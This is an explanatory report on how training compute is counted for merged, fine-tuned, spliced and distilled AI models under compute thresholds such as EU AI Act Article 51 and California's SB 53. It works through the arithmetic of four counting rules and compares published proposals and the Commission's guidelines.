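# How training compute is counted for merged and derivative AI models under legal thresholds

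## Training compute, legal thresholds and models made from other models

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments have used it to decide which models create safety duties for their developers. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations, its developer may have to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. The European Union and California have such thresholds in force, and several bills before the United States Congress contain one.

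The thresholds suit a model that one company trains from scratch, but many models are made from existing ones. A developer can lightly retrain an existing model's weights (also called parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) or combine the weights of two or more models into one, which is called merging. Either way, the result is a derivative model, and the models that supplied its weights are its parents. Making the derivative may take almost no computation, even though its abilities come from parents that took a great deal to train.

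### What a FLOP is, and how many a model takes

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends using "FLOP" only for the number of operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens that number to the distance a car has traveled.

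For language models, a short formula gives the total to a fair approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. The factor of six comes from matrix multiplication. Nearly all of a model's parameters are in large matrices, and a layer with weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. For each token, every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

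Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two of the same size. One calculates the gradient for the weights, which is used to adjust them, and the other calculates the gradient for the layer's input, which is used in the layer below. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token to the forward pass's 2, for a total of 6. A model that is only answering questions does no backward pass, so it uses about 2.

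Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would take more than six years to do this computation, and a thousand such chips would take about two and a half days. The total is the same either way, so lawmakers can write a compute threshold into a statute without knowing anything about the hardware. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

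The formula omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and any intermediate results that the developer computes twice to save memory. A larger uncertainty is which activities belong in the total. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and that published estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. They leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. These omissions rarely change the order of magnitude for a model trained from scratch, but the total for a derivative depends almost entirely on which activities are counted.

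### Why laws count operations

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability because they want to find models that could do serious harm, preferably before release. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more compute, data and parameters. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

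Ability can also be estimated in other ways, mainly with test scores, but Heim favors compute largely because it is convenient. Developers can calculate it from the planned size of the model and its data, so they can start precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, before training begins. A cloud company can check roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Because a run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Compute is also hard to game. Heim argues that a developer can deliberately lower a test score and keep a capable model, but a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a worse one.

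Compute is not a measure of danger, and its advocates do not claim that it is. Heim describes a threshold as a trigger for closer examination. The law journal article calls it a filter and sensibly cautions against relying on it too heavily, because researchers estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could reach a given level of ability three years later with a sixteenth of the operations, and a fixed threshold would miss the model.

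### How developers make models from other models

The most familiar method is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues to train a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Each step is an ordinary gradient step (a small adjustment of the weights based on the gradient) and takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Fine-tuning takes little compute because the dataset is small. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the compute used in its original training.

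Adapters are a lighter version of the same thing. In low-rank adaptation, the best-known kind, the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The developer can then fold the adapter in by replacing W with W + BA, which leaves the model with exactly the same size and layout as its parent. Training the adapter still takes gradient steps, but the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. This mainly saves memory, since it reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, to roughly 4 FLOP per parameter per token.

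Merging itself can be done without gradient steps. The simplest method is a weighted average of two models of identical shape, in which each new weight is λ times the first model's weight plus (1 − λ) times the second's, with λ between 0 and 1. This takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or 2.1 × 10^10 FLOP for a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Running one of those models takes 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so the whole merge uses about as much arithmetic as processing 1.5 tokens.

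A close relative of averaging works with differences from a common base. Subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy, and the remainder records what the fine-tuning changed. A developer with one copy tuned for mathematics and another for programming can then build

base + λ₁ × (mathematics copy − base) + λ₂ × (programming copy − base)

and hope to get some of both skills. Subtracting a difference instead of adding it can weaken a skill or a habit. More elaborate recipes discard the smallest changes first, or resolve cases where two copies moved the same weight in opposite directions. All of this is still simple arithmetic on stored numbers.

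Splicing takes even less compute because it only copies layers. The developer stacks whole layers from different models, say the first 24 layers of one 32-layer model and the last 24 of another, to get a 48-layer model with more parameters than either parent. But the layers on either side of the join never trained together, so developers often repair the stacked model with some further training, which does take gradient steps.

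The last method joins models as experts. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel blocks in a layer and a router, a small component that sends each token to one or a few of them. A developer can copy blocks from several finished models into this structure and average the remaining layers. The developer usually has to train the new router, although some recipes set it from a few example prompts without gradient steps. If the developer trains the joined model, the parameter count in the formula should include only the parameters each token passes through, which may be well below the model's full size.

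Averaging usually works only when the parent models share a common ancestor, which matters for counting compute. A network with two hidden units shows why. Each unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With input weights of 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of x. With input weights of −1 and 1, it computes the same function, since only the order of the units has changed. Averaging the two networks makes both input weights 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every x.

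The n hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways without changing the function, and two training runs from different random starts are unlikely to arrive at the same ordering. Fine-tuned copies of a single base model largely avoid this mismatch. They start from identical weights and a short training run changes them only a little, so the 17th unit in one copy still does roughly the same job as the 17th unit in the other. Researchers can sometimes reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, and copies that train separately for long enough can drift too far apart to average well. Still, the parents of a typical averaged language model share one large pre-training run, so adding up the parents' compute totals counts that run more than once.

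### The thresholds

The thresholds run from 10^23 to 10^26 operations. The lowest comes from the European Commission's guidelines on when it will treat a model as general-purpose. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10^25 has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model above 10^26. In the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses.

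President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. Three bills in Congress have since used the figure. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

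| Measure | Threshold | What lies above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Indicative sign of a general-purpose model | In use since 2025; not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | In force; applies since August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | "Frontier model" | In force since January 1, 2026 |
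| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 10^26 | Compulsory federal testing program | Bill; sent to committee September 29, 2025 |
| US, AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | 10^26, one of four alternative triggers | Disclosure about data, testing and compute | Bill; sent to committee March 26, 2026 |
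| US, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | "Frontier model" | Bill; sent to committee July 23, 2026 |

The two entries of 10^23 are unrelated. The units also differ slightly, since Article 51 counts floating-point operations, while the American order and bills count integer operations as well. Heim prefers the wider wording because a threshold should not depend on which number format a developer uses.

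Officials could change several of these thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU's 10^25, and under the FRONTIER Act a new Commerce Department official could raise that bill's figure but not lower it. The bill could also change the California row, because its pre-emption clause targets SB 53 and other state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a much stricter bill, defines prohibited systems by their capabilities and gives no compute threshold.

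*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 2 with more than 10^26. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above the higher one. Kumar and Manning note that they did not include companies that modify other developers' models, so the number of models under legal duties could be higher.

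How much higher depends on how regulators treat derivatives, where the reasons for using compute start to conflict. Heim's point about evasion holds only if the developer starts from scratch. Someone who merges finished models can get a capable one with almost no new compute, and a rule that counted only new compute would miss it. But a rule that also counted all the compute used to train the parent models could cover a hobbyist with a good desktop computer, although the high threshold was meant to single out the richest companies.

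Suppose a developer averages two lightly fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter model. The merged model's training compute could be 2.1 × 10^10 FLOP if only the averaging counts, 8.4 × 10^22 if the shared pre-training is counted once along with the small amount of later compute, or about 1.7 × 10^23 if the two parents' totals are added together. The last figure is over the EU's lower threshold, although neither parent reaches it. A law therefore needs a counting rule as well as a threshold to determine which figure applies.

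## Four ways to count a merged model's compute

Every counting rule for derivatives starts from the model's ancestry, which can be drawn as a graph. The graph contains the model and everything it descends from, including saved intermediate versions, with an arrow from each parent to each model that someone made from its weights. Branches can separate and join again, as they do when someone averages two fine-tunes of the same base. For each model m, w(m) is the number of operations it took to get from its parents to m. For a model trained from scratch, w(m) counts the whole training run. For a fine-tune it counts only the fine-tuning, and for an average it is a few operations per parameter.

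Four rules turn this drawing into a single figure:

new compute only: N(m) = w(m)

largest-parent count: L(m) = w(m) + the highest L(p) among the parents p

simple sum: S(m) = w(m) + the total of S(p) over all parents p

sum with shared ancestors counted once: U(m) = w(m) + the total of w(a) over all distinct ancestors a

L and S for a parent are found by applying the same rule to its own parents, and so on back to the models that have none. All four rules give the same figure for a model trained from scratch. For a fine-tuned model, counting new compute only gives a different figure from the other three rules, which still agree because there is only one parent. Those three differ when a model has two or more parents, so the choice among them affects the count for a merged model.

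The simple sum counts an ancestor's compute once for every route along the arrows from that ancestor to the finished model. The sum with shared ancestors counted once includes that compute only once, however many routes there are. The largest-parent count adds up the compute along the route with the highest total. Therefore, N ≤ L ≤ U ≤ S for every model.

### One base and three fine-tunes

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter base model on about 14.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Three teams each fine-tune a copy with another 10^23 FLOP, and someone then averages the weights of the three copies. The averaging takes so little compute that it counts as zero here.

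New compute only gives about 0. The largest-parent count is the base plus one fine-tune:

6 × 10^24 + 10^23 = 6.1 × 10^24

The simple sum takes the full total of each parent:

3 × (6.1 × 10^24) = 1.83 × 10^25

Counting the shared base once gives

6 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^23 = 6.3 × 10^24

Only the simple sum, 1.83 × 10^25 operations, passes the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it does so because it counts the base model's compute three times, once for each route from the base to the merged model. Making the base, the fine-tunes and the average took 6.3 × 10^24 operations in total. The best argument for counting shared ancestors once is that it is the only one of the four rules that always gives the compute actually used.

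The table adds three more cases. Each model trained from scratch takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each fine-tune takes 10^23.

| Merged model | New compute only | Largest-parent count | Shared ancestors counted once | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three fine-tunes of one base | about 0 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 × 10^25 |
| Two independently trained models joined as experts | about 0, plus any router training | 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
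| 32 fine-tunes of one base, merged in pairs over five rounds | about 0 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.95 × 10^26 |
| Average of ten saved versions from one training run | about 0 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^25 |

The two models joined as experts have no common ancestor, so neither sum counts any compute twice, and both give 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the number actually performed. The largest-parent count leaves out half of these operations, which keeps the model below the EU threshold.

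The simple sum works badly when models are repeatedly merged in pairs. Both parents in each round have the same total, so the figure doubles every time. Excluding fine-tuning, it rises from 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 after one round, then to 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 × 10^25, and then to 1.92 × 10^26. The model passes the EU threshold in the first round and California's 10^26 threshold in the fifth.

A developer can do this with two fine-tunes instead of 32 by averaging them in different proportions, then averaging the averages, and so on for five rounds. The result is still a weighted average of the original two, so the developer could make it in one step with the right proportions. The simple sum would be 1.22 × 10^25 for one step and 1.95 × 10^26 for five rounds, even though the weights are the same apart from rounding. The simple sum is therefore not much use as a description of a model, because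 it depends on the order in which the averaging was done.

The last row of the table covers averaging several versions of a model saved late in a single run. Developers often do this because the average tends to perform better on new data than any one version. The practice is already common in frontier development, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study that Heim wrote with Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. If the ten versions come from 91%, 92% and so on up to 100% of the way through the run, each includes nearly all of the run's compute, and the simple sum comes to 9.55 runs. But each version after the first adds only the compute used since the one before.

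None of the four formulas includes the mixing proportions. A parent counts the same whether it supplies 1% of an average or half. Lawmakers could multiply each parent's total compute by its share, but shares make sense only when the merged model is an average of its parents. When a developer instead adds the parents' differences from a common base to that base, the multipliers need not sum to one, and some may be negative.

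### What developers would do under each rule

Counting only new compute is the easiest rule to follow, since whoever does the merging needs only their own logs. Hobbyists and firms that customize other companies' models would favor it. But someone has to decide where the new work begins. A company with a model well above a threshold could average its last two saved versions, call the result a derivative and report almost nothing. A law could close that gap by counting all the compute the same company used on the model, but one company could still train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and give the weights to another, which trains it with 9 × 10^24 more. The finished model would have had 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and neither company would report more than half of it.

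The largest-parent count requires a total for each immediate parent, but not knowledge of how the parents are related, and repeated merging cannot accidentally inflate it. Companies that combine several models of similar size would also like it because it leaves out much of the compute behind the merged model. For example, ten unrelated models, each trained with just under 10^25 operations, could be combined into a mixture-of-experts model that would also count as just under 10^25, although nearly 10^26 operations went into it.

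A regulator who worries most about missing a dangerous model might prefer the simple sum, which needs the same records as the largest-parent count and never understates the compute used. A company that trains its models from scratch might also support it, since the burden would fall on competitors who merge. The drawback is that developers would avoid averaging closely related models, a useful technique that takes little compute, or would do it in as few steps as possible. Heim and co-authors use merging as their example of how a threshold can steer research, because the parents' compute can add up without a proportional gain in the merged model's abilities.

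Counting shared ancestors once encourages developers to merge models from the same family. Another fine-tune of the same base adds only the small amount of compute used to fine-tune it, while a model from a different family adds all of its pre-training compute. Companies that publish a popular base and want others to build on it would be comfortable with this rule. It requires better records than the other rules because a regulator must know both each parent's total, which can be hard to find, and whether two parents' totals include the same run. A developer could also lower the count by falsely claiming that two parents share a base.

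A regulator could often decide without the full ancestry. The sum with shared ancestors counted once lies between the largest parent's count and the simple sum, and both require only the parents' totals. If two parents used 3 × 10^24 each, their merge counts for at most 6 × 10^24 however they are related, which is under the EU threshold of 10^25. If either parent is above the threshold, the merge is too. The regulator would need to trace the family tree only when the largest parent is under the threshold and the simple sum is over it, as with the average of the three fine-tunes.

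### Two published proposals

The earlier proposal is a 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI companies. It recommends counting every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision, and excluding operations that a developer repeats only to save memory. It would also exclude discarded versions and branches, since nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. The Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

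Under its definition of a model, the Forum treats independently trained models as one if a developer combines them and then trains the result further to integrate them, and it counts all the computation. If the parts have never been trained together, as with a chat model and a separate safety filter, it counts the compute for each part separately.

For two unrelated parents of 6 × 10^24 FLOP joined as experts with a newly trained router, this gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP plus the router's training. Both sums give that figure, so the Forum's wording doesn't settle which one to use when parents share a base. It is also unclear whether the wording covers plain averages, because nobody trains the model after combining the weights. Read literally, the wording lets any joint training, however short, determine whether the parents count as one model. A developer who trains the router for an hour would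 have a single model above the EU threshold, while one who sets it from a few example prompts could report two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Forum also recommends that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. "Best" could mean the variant with the highest benchmark score or the one the developer judges best overall. Since anyone can make dozens of merges from one base, this would spare developers a lot of paperwork. It would also leave them some discretion over which variant regulators see.

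The Joint Research Centre study, which does not represent the Commission's position, addresses merging more directly. By default, Heim and co-authors would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. For merges of models trained on different data, they recommend counting a shared base once and adding the compute unique to each parent. For saved versions of one run, they recommend counting only the compute each version adds to the one before. Both recommendations amount to summing the compute and counting shared ancestors once.

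To make this rule easier to apply, they also propose exempting developers from tracking operations in detail if those operations together make up less than 20% of the total. In the worked case, the three fine-tunes account for just under 5%, so the developer could certify that they are minor and report only the base model's compute. The exemption would cover up to 14 fine-tunes of that size.

But the study recommends the largest-parent count when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from finished models. Under this count, ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 when combined, rather than 10^26. The study reasons that such a model resembles an ensemble, in which several separate models work on the same question, and that combining models this way mostly uses abilities they already have. It acknowledges that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model with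 many slightly smaller ones. It found no evidence that this would become common, and suggests that regulators reconsider if it does.

This exception is hard to defend except as a convenience. Under the study's rules, two unrelated parents of 6 × 10^24 each count as 1.2 × 10^25 if a developer averages them, but as 6 × 10^24 if the developer joins them as experts. The averaged model gets the higher count even though it is less likely to work, because averaging unrelated models usually ruins them, while joining them keeps large parts of both intact. The study also adds up the compute of separately trained text and image models when a developer fuses them before release, and it gives no clear reason to treat two text models differently. The Forum, by contrast, would include both parents once the joined model has had some further training.

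### When a model learns from another model's outputs

All of these rules trace copied weights, but developers can also transfer abilities without copying weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student model, usually a small one, to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher model. The student often learns from the scores the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. If the student starts from random weights, the ancestry drawing has no arrow between the two models, even though the student's abilities come partly from the teacher's training.

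Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind, separates three sources of compute in distillation. The models from the earlier examples show how much the choice among them matters. Training the 7-billion-parameter one as the student takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, as before. Running the 400-billion-parameter one as the teacher over the same 2 trillion tokens takes

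2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's total is 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP if only its own training counts, about 1.7 × 10^24 if generating the teacher's outputs also counts, and about 3.8 × 10^25 if the teacher's training counts too. The lowest figure is under both EU thresholds and the highest is over both.

Epoch AI and its co-writers object that policies typically count only the student's training compute, even though the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn. Their example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Large companies now use distillation routinely. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI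 Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned describes how a company could avoid the EU's threshold by training a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never offering it in the EU, and selling a student there that is nearly as capable but below the threshold.

The main argument against counting the teacher's training compute is that nobody knows how much of it to attribute to the student. Heim and co-authors conclude that even a regulator with full information about the teacher would find it exceptionally difficult to determine how its training compute affected the quality of the data it generated. Regulators would rarely have that information, because it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains text from a model, let alone which model. Heim and co-authors therefore recommend counting only the compute used to run the teacher when its weights stay fixed during distillation.

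The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models also lets providers leave out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation, although the guidelines do count the training behind merged weights. Even Epoch AI uses a narrow count in its own estimates, which add pre-training to post-training and exclude extras such as generating synthetic data.

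The Commission is stricter about the teacher's outputs. If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the cumulative total includes the forward passes that produced it, even for samples the provider discarded. Suppose the developer of the 7-billion-parameter student uses the teacher to generate 20 trillion tokens and keeps the best 2 trillion. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the student passes the 10^25 threshold, and almost all of its total comes from running the teacher. If the dataset is publicly accessible, generating it doesn't count, and the student's total is 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission reasons that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. That is a fair practical point, but it means that the totals for two identical students can differ by a factor of nearly 200.

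Heim and co-authors would leave out reusable synthetic text in both cases, since a developer who buys a dataset benefits from the same computation as one who generates it. They concede that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) noted that a provider who gets data from someone else may not know how many samples that person rejected, and proposed accepting reasonable estimates.

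Lawyers read the exclusion of the teacher's training differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advises that a distilled or quantized model carries the original's compute when a provider checks whether it is general-purpose. This makes sense for quantized models, which just store the parent's weights at lower precision, but it is hard to reconcile with the annex for distilled students. For that check, the annex counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" in the model itself.

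It is defensible to treat copied weights and copied outputs differently. A developer either started from a parent model's weights or did not, and an investigator can compare the two sets of weights. But a model can learn from anywhere between a few sentences and trillions of tokens of another model's output, and ordinary web text already contains a good deal of chatbot writing. If a teacher model's training compute counted toward every model that learned from its outputs, most new models would inherit some compute from most older ones.

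The difference gives developers a way to reset the count. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter merged model has an inherited total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer can use it to teach a new model of the same size, starting from random weights, on 2 trillion tokens. Training the student and running the teacher take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP together, less than a tenth of the inherited total. This is far more compute than a merge needs, and the student may turn out weaker than its teacher. If it isn't weaker, EU regulators can still classify it by benchmarks and other evidence of what it can do, which Harned notes Article 51 allows.

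## The EU's 10^25 threshold and the compute of merged weights

Article 51 of the EU AI Act does not mention merging. Its second paragraph bases the 10^25 presumption on "the cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. Recital 111, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, explains "cumulative". The total covers every activity meant to make the model more capable before its release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning.

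A developer could use this wording to argue that only new compute counts. Article 51(2) refers to the model's own training, and a plain average of existing weights involves no training. The company that pre-trained a parent intended to improve that parent, and may have released it long before anyone thought of the merge. However, the same argument would let someone who downloads a model and trains it further ignore the original pre-training, even though pre-training is the first activity on the recital's list.

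The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject this argument. In paragraph 119, the Commission asks providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, whatever the compute's original purpose. Paragraph 121 applies this to models made by merging or averaging weights, or by starting from existing weights. The cumulative total for such a model should include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights".

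A merged model's total must include the compute used to train the models it was made from, as well as any new compute. A company therefore can't reset its total by averaging its last two saved versions, and two companies can't stay under the threshold by splitting a training run between them.

The largest-parent count is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 121, because it omits the compute of every other parent. Heim and co-authors recommended it for mixture-of-experts models built from finished models, but the Commission made no such exception. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, listed mixture-of-experts models among those that inherit their parents' compute. The final text no longer mentions them by name, but it still covers "integrating pre-existing model weights", which includes copying blocks from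 finished models into a new one. A model that joins two unrelated parents of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each as experts would therefore count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so in practice paragraph 121 is the EU's rule until a court disagrees. This report uses the paragraph numbers in the text of July 18, 2025. Some cross-references in that text are three too low (paragraph 15 sends the reader to 115 for a definition in 118), and the numbers may differ in the version the Commission reportedly adopted on November 19, 2025, as C(2025) 7719.

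### Whether a shared base counts once

Paragraph 121 does not settle how to count compute when the parent models share an ancestor. For the earlier average of three fine-tunes, counting the shared base once gives 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, while simply summing the parents' compute gives 1.83 × 10^25, above it. The guidelines allow a 30% error in a provider's estimate, but these two figures differ by a factor of nearly three.

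The case for the simple sum starts with paragraph 118, which defines "training compute" as a property of a model. Each fine-tune is a model with a training compute of 6.1 × 10^24. If the developer has to include that figure for every set of weights in the merge, the total is 1.83 × 10^25, and paragraph 121 does not require the developer to subtract the overlap. Paragraph 122 gives examples of compute that providers may leave out, such as red-teaming and operations repeated to save memory, but a base already counted through another parent is not among them. Recital 111 can also support a broad count if its purpose is to bring powerful models to the Commission's attention. A developer who thinks the figure is misleading can contest the classification afterwards.

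The Act's wording favors counting the base once. Article 51(2) concerns the amount of computation used. Pre-training the base used 6 × 10^24 operations, and copying the finished weights three times used no more. Recital 111 refers to computation "across the activities", and the pre-training was one activity, regardless of how many models came out of it. The recital's purpose also favors this reading, because it treats compute as a sign of capability, and a second copy of the same base adds no capability that the first lacked.

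Paragraph 23 gives the same answer for a company that merges its own models. There the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, and it lists merging among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If the base, the three fine-tunes and their average are all one model, it makes little sense to count the pre-training three times. (The guidelines do not explain what happens when a company merges two models that had separate pre-training runs.)

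The annex also lets providers estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their hours of use, peak speed and average utilization. A developer who counted the base model's training run three times would overstate the chip-hours used.

The change in wording since the draft is weaker evidence. The AI Office had proposed including the compute used to train "the original models", which reads naturally as one total per parent. The final wording, "the combined model weights", is easier to read as a single body of weights with a single history, but the Commission may just have wanted a phrase that fitted averaging. The Commission also had expert advice to count a shared base once, from the study Heim and co-authors wrote for the pool of experts that contributed to the guidelines. It left that recommendation out of the text, and a lawyer could cite the omission for either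 side.

On balance, counting the base model's compute once is the better reading. The simple sum depends on the number of merging steps, which makes it a poor basis for a legal presumption.

Splicing also raises the question of how much of a parent's compute counts when a developer copies only some of its weights. Suppose a developer stacks the first 24 layers of one 32-layer model and the last 24 of another, and the two parents are unrelated and each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If paragraph 121 covers only the copied weights, the developer could argue that only three quarters of each parent's compute counts, for a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and stay under the threshold. Counting both parents in full gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

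The full count fits paragraph 119 better, because the discarded layers helped train the ones the developer kept. In the first parent, gradients reached the kept early layers through the discarded late layers at every training step. In the second, the kept late layers were trained on the outputs of the discarded early layers.

### Two meanings of "training compute"

The rule on merged weights may not apply at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Under paragraph 118, "training compute" means the cumulative total when a provider checks whether a model has systemic risk, but for a general-purpose model without systemic risk it means only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Paragraph 121 refers only to the cumulative total, so the narrower count has no stated rule for merges.

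One of the models that the European Commission used to set the lower threshold has 1.7 billion parameters and took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens. Averaging two light fine-tunes of it takes about 5 × 10^9 operations. If "the model" means only the merged model, its training compute is at most those 5 × 10^9 operations, or one 20-trillionth of the threshold, because no gradient step has updated its parameters. If the phrase also covers updates to the same weights before the merge, the total is at least 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the merged model is over the threshold, as its base is.

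The high figure is more sensible because the updates that gave the merged model its abilities all happened while training its parent models. It also avoids the odd result that a base model counts as general-purpose but an average of two of its fine-tunes does not. A defender of the low figure could point out that the Commission limited its rule for merged weights to the cumulative total.

If the high figure is right, how shared ancestors are counted matters here as well, because the average of two 7-billion-parameter fine-tunes from the earlier examples passes 10^23 only under the simple sum. The draft had set the threshold at 10^22, which the base model alone would have passed. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the small models behind the draft figure were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

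The exact figure matters less at this level, because the 10^23 criterion is only indicative. Under paragraph 20, a model below it is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model made by averaging the weights of two good chatbots usually can. But if the low figure were correct, almost every capable merge would be an exception, and a compute criterion would not help identify them.

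### What happens above 10^25

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Such a model also loses the exemptions from some documentation duties that the Act gives to open-source models. This loss particularly affects merging, which requires access to the models' weights and is often done with models that anyone can download. When someone other than the original provider merges the models, a separate test based on a third of the original model's training compute helps determine whether that person becomes a provider.

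A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. For a model trained from scratch, the two weeks can start before training does, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute while planning the pre-training run. A merge needs no such planning, so a developer with two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, neither of which requires notification, can join them and have a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP within minutes. The Commission asks providers whose models start below the threshold to keep monitoring total compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

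In the notification, the provider has to give its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how it reached the estimate, including any approximations. For a merged model, this would show the Commission how the provider treated shared ancestors. But a provider whose own count is under the threshold does not have to send a notification, so the developer who averages the three fine-tunes and arrives at 6.3 × 10^24 reports nothing, even if the Commission would have arrived at 1.83 × 10^25. The Commission would probably have to use its power to request information to discover the disagreement.

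A provider that notifies the European Commission may argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The argument would usually be that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and the amount of training data. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, and it does not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model.

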